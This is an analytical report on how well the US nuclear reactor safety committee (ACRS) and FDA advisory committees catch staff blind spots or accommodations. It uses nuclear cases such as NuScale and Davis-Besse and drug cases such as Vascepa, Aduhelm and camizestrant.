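In the first part of the episode, the committee caught a material flaw that both NuScale and the staff had overlooked. The staff had accepted the design and had no open questions left about it. The committee raised the flaw in its meetings, before any accident or leak, and NuScale changed the design. There is no sign that the staff had noticed the diluted water earlier and let it pass. Lu blames the tables in which NuScale's engineers, years before, had ranked the physical processes they would need to model. Boron dilution received proper attention only after they had built much of the analysis without it.

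By June 2020 everybody knew about the problem, so ignorance doesn't explain what followed. The staff accepted a fix for the first part of the accident and moved the rest to a later stage. This has some features of accommodation. A reviewer said at the time that his colleagues had relaxed a requirement. His supervisor denied this but described a case in which they had set aside a standard assumption. The staff also have good arguments on their side, since they commissioned new calculations and wrote down their reasons, and the NRC's licensing process does leave operating procedures until later.

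On balance, there was first a shared blind spot and then, probably, a mild accommodation that the committee partly went along with. The accommodation is much less certain than the blind spot, because it depends on whether the risk during recovery was serious enough to require an answer before certification. In 2020, the experts who had studied that risk most closely disagreed about this.

The NRC certified the design in 2023. By then NuScale had applied for approval of a larger version, the US460, whose modules each produce about 77 megawatts of electricity instead of 50. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) describes two changes NuScale made to address concerns from the first review. The company added more holes and slots at several heights in the riser, and it put baskets of boron inside the containment. After the emergency valves open,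 water dissolves the boron and carries it back to the core.

Lu had proposed a passive system for adding boron in 2020, but his supervisor had found it neither required nor necessary. Its appearance five years later suggests that the hardware solution was practicable, which weakens the case for having relied on operators' procedures instead. It does not prove that the smaller reactor was dangerous, since the new modules run at higher power and nobody has built the old ones.

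The committee concluded in May 2025 that NuScale had resolved the problem, although the calculated margin against a restart was small. It asked the company to state how cautious its assumptions were. The US460 also doesn't need the exemption that the first design needed from an NRC rule on controlling the reaction after shutdown. The committee wrote one letter for the whole second review, compared with 28 for the first.

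### Core melt and emergency cooling, 1966

The other cases here are well known because something went wrong or caused a public quarrel. Like NuScale, they were chosen for their prominence, so they can't be used to calculate what share of problems the committee catches. That would require examining the hundreds of forgotten reviews.

In the early 1960s the AEC's reviewers relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if everything else failed. Then utilities began ordering much larger reactors. A large core produces so much heat, even after shutdown, that it can melt if it loses its cooling water. The committee came to doubt that the containment would survive a meltdown, because molten fuel might burn through the reactor vessel and then the building's floor.

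The issue became pressing in 1966, when the committee reviewed Dresden-3 in Illinois and Indian Point-2 in New York. Members pushed for better emergency cooling at both plants, and several wanted future reactors to have some protection against a core that had already melted. David Okrent, who chaired the committee that year, later described how it drafted a general letter on the subject but held it back when the AEC offered to set up a task force.

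The task force, led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported in 1967. It judged a meltdown improbable and emergency cooling reliable, but conceded that if the cooling failed, the containment might fail too. Walker and Wellock, in their history of nuclear regulation, credit the reactor committee with being the first to raise the alarm. On substance, this was a very important catch, because from then on the AEC's case for large reactors depended on preventing a meltdown rather than containing one.

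Because the committee did not publish a letter, outsiders had no dated warning, and the task force gave the AEC another year to license plants on the assumption that emergency cooling worked. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe before it reached the core. Long public hearings followed, and the AEC adopted stricter rules for emergency cooling at the end of 1973. The tests were too small to show that a real plant's cooling would fail, but they showed how little anyone had tested the equipment on which the AEC now relied.

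### Counting on containment pressure

After a pipe break, emergency pumps take hot water from the bottom of the containment and return it to the reactor. If the water is close to boiling, bubbles form at the pump inlet, and the pump loses flow or breaks. Steam from the accident raises the pressure in the containment, which suppresses the bubbles. An owner who counts on this pressure in the safety analysis can show that the pumps will work with hotter water, and can sometimes run the reactor at higher power.

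Pumps that rely on accident pressure work only if the containment is intact. A leak in the building could disable the cooling, and the core could then melt with the last barrier already breached. In 1970 the AEC advised designers not to rely on this pressure. The staff later allowed it at a number of older plants, and in 1997 the committee itself accepted reliance on small amounts of it in a few cases.

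The committee became more critical as owners asked for larger credits over longer periods. Between 2009 and 2011, with the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as a main example, it argued that an owner should first show that changing the equipment to remove the need for the credit was impractical. The staff preferred to keep allowing the credit, with better guidance on uncertainties and margins, and the Commission sided with the staff in March 2011.

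This case is best described as a disagreement on the record about how much independence two safety barriers need. It was not a blind spot, because both sides understood the physics. The staff relaxed an earlier rule, which fits one part of the definition of accommodation, but they could point to analyses suggesting that the added risk was small. When Browns Ferry's owner applied again in 2015 to raise the plant's power, it no longer relied on the pressure, which was what the committee had wanted.

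### Three Mile Island

The committee reviewed Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania before the NRC licensed it. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the unit stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They took it to mean the system was full and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

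The committee had come close to giving a warning. In 1977, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority and a consultant to the committee, analysed small leaks in reactors from the same manufacturer and found that the level in the pressurizer could mislead operators. Jesse Ebersole, a committee member, used this work to question the company that wanted to build the Pebble Springs plant in Oregon. This doesn't count as a catch, because the question stayed in that one review and neither the committee nor the staff warned plants that were already running.

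President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its October 1979 report described the reactor committee as a group of part-time members with a very small staff, which depended on the NRC's staff to follow up its concerns. Ebersole's question shows why this matters, since it came up at one plant and somebody had to raise it at the others.

The Kemeny Commission wanted to keep the committee and strengthen it. It recommended that members stay part-time, because full-time federal employment might compromise their independence and quality, but that they have more staff for independent analysis. They would no longer have to review every licence application. When they did review one, they would have the right to raise any safety issue in the licensing proceedings and require a formal answer from the agency. The committee would also be able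 to start a rulemaking on a problem common to many plants.

Congress kept the committee's duty to review every application. The NRC adopted a weaker version of the last idea, under which the committee may recommend a new rule and the agency replies in writing within 90 days. The Kemeny proposal would have given the committee more time for problems like Michelson's, but it would also have ended the automatic referral that later brought the NuScale design to the committee after the staff had no more questions.

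### Davis-Besse, 2001 and 2002

In early 2001, inspectors found dangerous cracks around nozzles in the lid of a reactor vessel in South Carolina. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of similar plants, asking those with the most vulnerable nozzles to inspect them by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling the following spring.

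The staff were unconvinced and drafted an order to shut the plant down. After several meetings with the company, they settled at the end of November on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. The delay did not lead to an accident, but in March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was left there to hold in the pressure.

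The date is the clearest case of accommodation in this group, because the staff took a stricter position in writing before the company's schedule came up and a weaker one afterward. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the staff had acted largely to reduce the financial effect on FirstEnergy. But the staff had also received new information about the company's past inspections before it changed position. Some of that information was false, as FirstEnergy admitted in a 2006 settlement with federal prosecutors. The cavity was closer to a shared blind spot, because the bulletin concerned cracks and few people expected a leak to remove so much steel.

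The committee knew about the cracking. The staff consulted it in July 2001 while preparing the bulletin, and the committee supported sending it. The subject seems to have come up again at the committee's November meeting, while the staff and FirstEnergy were still arguing about the date. The committee appears to have written no letter about the February compromise before the staff accepted it. Nobody could have told the committee about the cavity before it was discovered in March.

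The law did not require the staff to consult the committee on Davis-Besse's inspection date, because the decision concerned a running plant rather than an application for a new reactor. The staff never formally referred the compromise to the committee, so the case shows little about how well the members would have judged it.

| Case | What staff had accepted | What the committee saw | What it said | What changed |
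|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, 2020 | A design with no open questions, then a fix for only part of the accident | Nearly boron-free water outside the core and no proven way to recover | No conclusion in June; in July, approve but prove recovery before a licence | Riser holes and new valve settings; boron baskets in the larger design |
| Core melt, 1966 | Containment as the last barrier | A melted core could breach it | Asked for better emergency cooling at two plants; held back a general letter | A task force, better emergency cooling and, after failed tests, stricter rules |
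| Containment pressure, 2009–2011 | Pumps that need accident pressure to work | A containment leak could also disable core cooling | Change the equipment first where practicable | The Commission kept the credit, with new guidance on margins |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A plant whose pressurizer level could mislead operators | A consultant's analysis of the problem | One member's question about a different plant | Nothing before the accident; later, a right to written replies on proposed rules |
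| Davis-Besse, 2001–2002 | Inspection by 16 February, not 31 December | Nozzle cracking in general, not the cavity | Supported the bulletin; apparently no letter on the date | Nothing before the discovery; mandatory inspections from 2003 |

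## How often do FDA advisory committees change the agency's decision?

By law, every new reactor design goes to the ACRS, but the FDA mostly decides which products its advisory committees review, what it asks about them and who sits on each committee.

### From application to vote

The FDA has 31 standing committees. It has complete discretion over whether to convene one for a drug or a biological product such as a vaccine, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*. An application goes first to a review division, whose staff have often advised the company on its trials. The agency then decides whether outsiders should also review it.

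The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 makes it slightly harder for the FDA to skip the committee. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, before the agency approves a drug that nobody has ever marketed, it must either refer the drug to a committee or summarize in writing why it did not. The summary can be a few sentences long. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that Joseph Daval and colleagues at Harvard found the agency's stated reasons for skipping committees broad. They urged the FDA to publish criteria so that the public could check each decision against them.

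Makers of high-risk medical devices have an extra right to request a panel review, which the FDA must normally grant unless a panel has already reviewed much the same information. But a company that is satisfied with its agreement with FDA staff has little reason to request one.

Before a meeting, the review division and the company each write a briefing paper, and the division drafts the questions for the committee. At the meeting, both sides present their case and members of the public may speak. The members then discuss the questions, vote and explain their votes. Members of an FDA committee can raise a new problem in discussion, but they vote only on the agency's questions. The ACRS, by contrast, writes its own letter and can raise a new problem there, as it did with NuScale's boron.

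The wording of those questions matters. On 30 July 2026 a committee considered RP1, a modified herpes virus that the company Replimune had tested with an existing drug against advanced melanoma. The trial, IGNYTE, had no comparison group. According to Replimune (2026), the FDA asked: "Are the efficacy results from IGNYTE evaluable and clinically meaningful?" The committee voted yes, 10 to 3. The question combined two issues and did not ask whether the FDA should approve the drug. BioSpace's *Replimune overcomes ‘messy data’ to secure positive adcomm vote for melanoma therapy* quotes the radiologist Lawrence Schwartz, who called the data "messy" but voted yes.

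The FDA says it focuses more on the reasoning behind committee members' votes than on the totals, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*. That is sensible, since the totals don't distinguish a reluctant yes from an enthusiastic one. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the agency took the advice, because a transcript full of doubts can support either decision.

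Anyone can apply to join a committee, but the FDA picks the members. It asks voting members to have relevant expertise, be able to interpret complex data and give objective advice, and it invites them to serve for up to four years (FDA, 2026). Some panels also include patient or consumer representatives. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes permanent members, who serve these terms, from temporary voting members, whom the FDA adds to particular meetings for their expertise.

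Temporary members can supply knowledge that a general cancer panel lacks. According to an agency insider cited in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, a hiring freeze kept the FDA from recruiting specialists in the relevant diseases when such a panel reviewed four applications in May 2025. But using temporary members also lets the agency choose some of the voters after it knows which product they will judge.

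### What the FDA did after the votes

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. They compared the committee's vote on one main question per meeting with the FDA's final action. The two differed in 22 percent of cases, and in three-quarters of those the FDA was stricter than its advisers. Researchers call such differences discordance.

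*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports 62 cases in which the FDA was stricter than its committee. In 48 of them, the agency held back a new product that the committee had supported. It later approved 29 of those products, so the stricter decision often delayed approval.

The 21 decisions in which the FDA was more lenient than its committee matter more for accommodation. They account for about 6 percent of all meetings, and 12 of them concerned safety actions, such as adding a warning to a product already on sale or withdrawing it. The FDA disagreed with its committee after 13 of the 27 meetings about safety actions, compared with about one in five of the rest. It may be reluctant to add a warning because considering one means reopening its own earlier approval. It may also just be slow, since Zhang told Brennan that the study counted a safety action as refused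 if the FDA had not taken it within a year.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to disagree with a divided committee than with a united one. Members' conflicts of interest, public speakers and media coverage made no detectable difference.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Of these, 219 included a vote on a new drug. They checked the outcome a year after each vote and again on 30 November 2022.

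| FDA action on new drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced. Across all types of decision, the FDA's action matched the vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88 percent.

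Zhang's group found the FDA stricter than its advisers and Daval's group found it more willing to approve, mostly because the two groups waited different lengths of time for the agency to act. In the one-year figures from Daval and colleagues, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that committees supported and approved 8 that they opposed. The FDA was therefore stricter in 73 percent of the disagreements, close to Zhang's 75 percent. By November 2022, only 5 of the drugs that committees supported still lacked approval, and the FDA had approved 20 that they had opposed.

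With a longer follow-up, Daval's group, which studied only drugs, found that the FDA eventually followed 23 of 26 votes on safety actions, so delay probably explains much of the gap in Zhang's data.

When the FDA approves a drug years after a negative vote, it may be responding to new evidence rather than overruling the committee. The median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, which is long enough for new trials. But the FDA seldom asked the committee whether the new evidence answered its objection. Only eight drugs came back for a second vote, six of them after a negative first vote. All eight won the second vote, and the FDA approved them.

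Sometimes the FDA did not wait for the evidence its advisers wanted. Committees voted to delay the cancer drugs olaparib and selinexor until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both before then. The agency did wait for the trial of pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, but it did not reconvene the committee to discuss the results.

### Fewer drugs reach a committee

These figures cover only the products that the FDA chose to refer to a committee. Craven describes an earlier study in which Daval's group found that committees had reviewed 114, or 24 percent, of the 482 new drugs the agency approved from 2010 to 2021. The share fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021. Ten of the 114 had received a negative vote, including the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm.

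The 6 percent is a share of approved drugs, so it omits any drug that a committee helped to stop. The starting point was also unusually high, since McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes* reports 37 percent for novel drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. But 6 percent is still far below that average. Daval's group also found that drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, with meetings on new drugs down from 26 to 8.

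Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA holds fewer committee meetings because it may have become more selective, may want to save money and effort, or may rely more on its own reviewers and on industry experts. The pandemic is a weaker explanation because the agency could meet online. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 scoping review, interprets the decline as a sign that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. The counts can't establish a motive. But if the FDA had mainly stopped referring easy cases, disagreement over the remaining hard ones would likely have been more common, and the agreement rate stayed about the same.

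Agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees dropped sharply in 2025. BioSpace reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, down from an average of twelve a year from 2021 to 2024. After three of the seven, the FDA decided against the committee's vote. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and it rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one.

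The 2025 rate, three out of seven, is 43 percent, compared with the 16 percent Jefferies reported for 2020 to 2024. If the true rate were still 16 percent, three or more discordant decisions out of seven would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the 2025 rate is about 10 to 82 percent. The Jefferies counts also can't simply be added to Daval's series. Jefferies counted five meetings in 2020 and Daval's group counted 18, presumably because the bank used a narrower definition.

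After a July 2025 meeting on the antipsychotic Rexulti, the FDA held no committee meeting on a drug application for nine months. McKenzie notes in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the agency's vaccine advisers still met twice to choose strains for the coming seasons. The gap ended on 30 April 2026, when the cancer committee reviewed two AstraZeneca drugs. It voted 6 to 3 against camizestrant for breast cancer and 7 to 1 in favor of Truqap for prostate cancer.

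By the end of July 2026, committees had voted on at least five applications from companies, including one for each of the two AstraZeneca drugs. The other three were for Moderna's flu vaccine, Capricor's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and Replimune's RP1. The Moderna vaccine won unanimous support (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*), while a panel voted against the Capricor treatment. In a sixth vote, on a different kind of question, a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or worked (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

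The FDA has gone against at least one vote, by approving camizestrant in September. It is too early to calculate a rate for the year, because there are so few cases that a single decision can move it by 20 percentage points. BioSpace's *Verdicts for Summit/Akeso, Capricor, Vertex mark FDA’s stacked November* gives 22 November as the date for the decision on Capricor.

### Why agreement does not measure catches

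Whether a committee changed a decision depends on what the FDA would have done without it. The agreement studies compare the committee's vote with the FDA's final action, but not with the staff's position before the vote.

A high agreement rate could mean that the FDA defers to its advisers, or that its staff did sound work and a competent panel reached the same conclusion from the same trial results. Daval and colleagues add that advisers may be predicting what the agency already intends to do, or that the agency may organize a meeting to favour the decision it wants. In the last case, a perfect agreement rate would be a bad sign. Under any of these explanations, the committee may not have caught any mistakes.

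Discordance is just as hard to interpret, and camizestrant is an example. In AstraZeneca's trial, patients switched to the drug when a blood test found a particular mutation, before scans showed the cancer growing. According to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca's camizestrant ambitions stumble as FDA panel rejects novel oral SERD proposal*, the FDA's own reviewers told the committee that the trial did not show whether switching early helped patients in the long run. Six of the nine voters agreed, but the committee had not caught a problem that the staff had missed.

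Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote* reports that the FDA then asked for more analyses and delayed its decision to study them. On 4 September the agency granted accelerated approval, which allows earlier approval on indirect evidence of benefit. The FDA (2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet confirmed a meaningful benefit from treating at that point, which was the committee's main doubt, and it made further studies of this a condition of the approval. The agency also had new analyses that the committee never saw, but a count of votes records the decision only as going against the committee.

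FDA staff were more sceptical of RP1 than the committee was. An FDA official had called the trial's results "unreliable and difficult to interpret" before ten members voted that they were evaluable and meaningful. If the agency follows such a vote, the case counts as agreement even though the outside experts accepted weaker evidence than the staff wanted.

Voting records also leave out the effects of expecting a meeting. The prospect of a public session makes FDA staff firmer, and it may also lead a company to run a better trial or drop a weak application. This deterrence could be worth more than all the problems that committees visibly catch, but it presumably weakens when a company can expect approval without a meeting.

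A better study would compare the staff's position in the briefing paper with the committee's view and the final decision, then follow the product for years to see who was right. It would also need to look at products that the FDA never referred to a committee.

### How much does referral matter?

Suppose the FDA receives 100 applications, and its staff have made an accommodation in 10 of them. A committee detects half of the accommodations it sees, and the FDA heeds two-thirds of the warnings. The two-thirds is based on Daval's longer follow-up, in which the drug remained unapproved after roughly that share of negative votes. The other numbers are invented, since nobody knows how common accommodations are or how many of them a committee would find.

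If the FDA refers half of the applications at random, five of the 10 accommodations reach a committee. The committee warns about 2.5 of them, and the FDA stops about 1.7 (10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2/3). If the FDA refers 6 percent at random, it stops 0.2, or one accommodation in every 500 applications. Even if it refers every application, it stops only 3.3 of the 10.

The example also shows that an agreement rate can mislead. Suppose the committee that sees 50 applications supports all but the 2.5 it warns about, and the FDA disagrees only when it ignores a warning. The agreement rate is then about 98 percent. A committee that supported all 50 and missed every problem would score 100 percent if the FDA approved them all.

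The FDA does not refer applications at random, however, and the result depends on how many of the accommodations are among those it sends.

| Applications referred | Accommodations among them | Accommodations stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 50, at random | 5 | 1.7 |
| 6, at random | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 6, mostly the doubtful ones | 4 | 1.3 |
| 50, but few of the doubtful ones | 1 | 0.3 |
| 6, none of the doubtful ones | 0 | 0 |

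If staff refer the contested cases, and these include most of the accommodations, six well-chosen meetings do almost as much as fifty random ones. This is the best defence of the FDA's low referral rate. It would also mean that the fall in that rate from 59 to 6 percent has done much less harm than the calculation based on random referral suggests.

A settled compromise, like the forty-hour pump test, usually looks routine to the people who decide on referral, but the defence assumes that they see it as contested. Staff could refer every open dispute to a committee in good faith and still not refer most of their compromises. If some staff also avoid meetings that might embarrass them, the result moves towards the bottom of the table, and more meetings on other products would not help.

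## What happened when FDA committees reviewed plans that agency staff had helped to shape?

Compromises between FDA staff and companies usually leave little trace, but special protocol assessments are an exception. Before a trial starts, the two sides agree in a signed letter that its design could support approval. If the agency later refers the drug to an advisory committee, outside experts judge a trial whose design the staff have already accepted.

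Amarin had an agreement of this kind for its heart drug Vascepa, but a committee voted against the drug. Biogen had no such agreement to rely on when its trials of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm went wrong, but it worked with FDA staff for more than a year on how to interpret them. The committee that reviewed Aduhelm still voted against it. A committee also voted against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant, although the company said the agency had accepted its trial design.

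### How a special protocol assessment works

The company normally meets the review division after its mid-sized phase 2 trials. It then submits the complete protocol for one trial, along with a statistical plan, its reasons for the main design choices and a list of specific questions. FDA's guidance on the procedure, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), excludes clinical trials that have already started enrolling patients.

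The division's director decides whether to accept the request, and the staff aim to answer within 45 days. They concentrate on critical features such as who may enter the trial, the dose, the endpoints (the outcomes the trial measures) and the planned analyses. They then send either an agreement or a letter explaining why they don't agree. If they don't agree, the company can revise the protocol, ask for a meeting or run the trial anyway.

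After an agreement, the FDA still judges the whole application, and it can refuse a drug whose trial followed the protocol and met its endpoint. But once testing has begun, the law lets the division change the agreed design only if the company consents in writing or the director finds that a serious scientific issue has emerged since then that is essential to judging whether the drug is safe or works.

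Examples of such issues in the guidance include new data that cast doubt on whether the agreed endpoint matters to patients, and a safety problem that appears in the same class of drugs. Others are changes in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or incomplete information that the company gave the staff. If the company departs from the protocol, the agreement no longer binds the FDA.

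Before withdrawing an agreement, the director must give the company written reasons and offer it a meeting. The director can also consult an advisory committee. Afterwards the company is entitled to another meeting and can appeal to more senior officials.

The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements from 1997 to 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1 percent of them. The FDA credits its careful reviews, but the legal bar for withdrawal is also high. If staff knowingly accept a weak endpoint because a better trial would take too long, they have little ground for backing out once the trial begins, because they already knew about the weakness. The guidance does leave some room by counting a "reevaluation" of existing knowledge as grounds for withdrawal. An advisory committee is not a party to the agreement, so its members can say that the endpoint was weak from the start.

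### Vascepa and the fish-oil trial

Vascepa is a purified fish oil that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. By 2013 Amarin was selling it to people with very high levels, above 500 milligrams per decilitre. The company also wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people on statins with levels between 200 and 500.

Amarin's trial for this group, ANCHOR, gave 702 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial was far too small and short to show whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks. The special protocol assessment let the company use triglyceride levels as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. According to Pink Sheet (2013), the FDA's condition was that Amarin have a trial of actual cardiovascular outcomes, REDUCE-IT, well under way when it applied for approval.

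ANCHOR met its endpoint in 2011, but around the same time, large trials of other drugs that improve blood fats were failing. NEJM (2013) reports that the FDA's review cited three of them, ACCORD-Lipid, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE. These trials found no cardiovascular benefit from adding niacin or fibrates, two older types of drug, to statins.

The FDA therefore asked its advisers whether Vascepa's effect on blood fats was enough to approve the drug before REDUCE-IT finished. On 16 October 2013 they voted 9 to 2 against. The chairman, Robert Smith, said the committee was unsure how large the effect on triglycerides was and whether it would improve cardiovascular outcomes. REDUCE-IT had enrolled more than 6,000 of its planned 8,000 patients, and Amarin expected it to finish in 2016.

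The staff, not the committee, raised the decisive doubt. They had cited the failed trials in their review and built the committee's question around them. The staff had already changed their minds by the time of the vote, so it confirmed their view rather than catching a problem they had missed.

Amarin cut jobs after the vote, according to FDAnews' *FDA Pulls Amarin’s SPA for Vascepa Trial, Casting Further Doubt on sNDA* (2013). On 29 October, Amarin disclosed that the FDA had withdrawn the agreement. Citeline's *RESCINDED* reports that Amarin's shares fell 16 percent in after-hours trading.

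Amarin appealed, arguing that the committee had answered the wrong question and would have supported approval if it had voted on the use described in the agreement. The company had some reason to feel cheated, since it had run the trial the staff wanted and got the result they asked for. But lowering triglycerides in these patients is worthwhile mainly if it prevents heart attacks and strokes, and the failed trials bore directly on whether it does. In January 2014 the review division refused to reinstate the agreement. The shares fell another 24 percent, to $1.73, according to BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014). Further appeals within the agency also failed.

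In the REDUCE-IT trial, which reported in 2018, 17 percent of patients on Vascepa had a major cardiovascular event over about five years, compared with 22 percent on placebo. A new committee voted unanimously for a wider label in 2019, and the FDA agreed. The members had some doubts about the placebo, which contained mineral oil. RAPS's *FDA advisory committee votes unanimously in favor* quotes one who wondered whether the oil was more harmful than people had thought. If it did harm the control group, the trial exaggerated the drug's benefit.

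In hindsight, many patients waited six years for a drug that probably helps them. This doesn't mean the committee was wrong in 2013, because ANCHOR could not have shown that the drug would work. In 2020 AstraZeneca stopped a large trial of another fish-oil drug that also lowered triglycerides, because the trial was unlikely to show a benefit. Although Vascepa succeeded, triglycerides predicted outcomes poorly, as the staff had come to fear.

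### Aduhelm and the joint working group

Aduhelm (aducanumab) is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients in total. In March 2019 the company stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail.

Data that arrived after the cut-off for that analysis made the results harder to interpret. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group.

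Biogen met FDA staff in June 2019, and they agreed to work through the data together. Investigators for two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year. Biogen and the staff favoured the explanation that too few patients in ENGAGE, the trial that failed, had received the full high dose for long enough, partly because Biogen had changed the dosing rules midway. This was plausible, but they had arrived at it after seeing the trial results. When Biogen applied for approval in 2020, some of the officials judging the application had spent a year helping to develop its central argument.

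The FDA and Biogen produced a joint briefing document for the committee meeting on 6 November 2020. The agency's clinical reviewers, under Billy Dunn, the head of its neuroscience office, called the EMERGE results "exceptionally persuasive". The agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, disagreed in a separate review attached to the document. He thought that the two trials contradicted each other, that the explanations for ENGAGE's failure were unconvincing, and that Biogen needed to run another trial.

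The committee's eleven voting members answered four questions.

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, considered without ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial support its effectiveness? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that it affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all this, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

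Several members objected to the first question because it told them to ignore the failed trial. Nobody answered yes to the last one.

Massie had made the main objection in writing before the meeting, so the committee did not discover it. The officials running the review had rejected his view, but the vote showed that experts outside the working group overwhelmingly shared it. Confirming a known objection is a smaller contribution than finding a new one, but it matters when an agency is divided and the side that worked with the company is in charge.

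### Approval on a different basis

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm anyway, through accelerated approval, the route it later used for camizestrant. It relied on amyloid removal as a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* (Gingery, 2023) reports that officials had told the committee they were not considering this route. They later told House investigators that they had used data from several development programmes that were not available when the committee met.

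Three members of the committee resigned, objecting both to being overruled and to the FDA's use of grounds for approval that it had never asked them to assess. The third question came closest to those grounds because it asked about the drug's effect on the biology of the disease, but a drug can have such an effect without helping patients. The negative vote probably stopped an ordinary approval based on EMERGE, but the agency found another way to approve the drug.

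In December 2022, the two House committees reported that the FDA's collaboration with Biogen was unusual and poorly recorded, and that the joint briefing document did not adequately represent the disagreement inside the agency. According to their report, the FDA considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review. Gingery notes that the investigators wanted guidelines for joint briefing documents.

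In January 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reported on 24 drugs that had received accelerated approval. The report raised concerns about three, including Aduhelm. It cited disagreement among the FDA's experts and the agency's poor records of its dealings with the company.

The FDA answered that frequent contact with companies is part of its job, because it needs to understand the data it judges. It said an internal review had found its contacts with Biogen appropriate, and it promised better records. There is a good case for some of this collaboration, because patients had few options, the trials had ended in confusion, and Biogen held data the staff needed. But the staff could have analysed the data with Biogen and then let other people judge the application.

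The scientific defence of the approval later became stronger. In 2022 lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27 percent in a trial. The amyloid surrogate was therefore more reasonable than many critics had thought, but this result could not show that Aduhelm worked. The FDA had required a further trial to test whether it did, but Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial early, without an answer.

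Of the three drugs, Aduhelm is the most likely case of accommodation. The FDA normally expects two convincing trials, or one backed by strong supporting evidence. After a year of joint work, its clinical reviewers were ready to accept one positive trial and one failed trial. Massie's dissent shows that the evidence did not compel this conclusion. But Dunn and his colleagues may have believed in the drug from the beginning, and without a written record of an earlier, stricter position, it is hard to show that taking part in the working group changed their minds.

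### Camizestrant and the question from 2021

On 3 February 2021, FDA staff asked AstraZeneca to justify its plan for camizestrant, which was to test patients' blood repeatedly and switch their treatment as soon as a mutation appeared. At a minimum, the staff wanted the company to tell patients that they might be giving up a treatment that was still working. Five years later, the committee voted 6 to 3 against the drug because of the weakness the staff had asked about.

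In the FDA (2026) transcript of the committee meeting, agency reviewer Joshua Donaldson says that these were preliminary comments on a meeting request and that the company cancelled the teleconference. AstraZeneca randomized its first patient in September 2021.

AstraZeneca's slides for the committee, *Camizestrant + CDK4/6i for Treatment of HR-positive, HER2-negative Advanced Breast Cancer* (2026), describe the same exchange differently, giving February 2021 as the date of "Study Design and Primary Endpoint Alignment". The two accounts may be compatible if the company took the staff's comments as acceptance with advice. Neither history presented to the committee lists a special protocol assessment, which would have required the two sides to write down what they had agreed.

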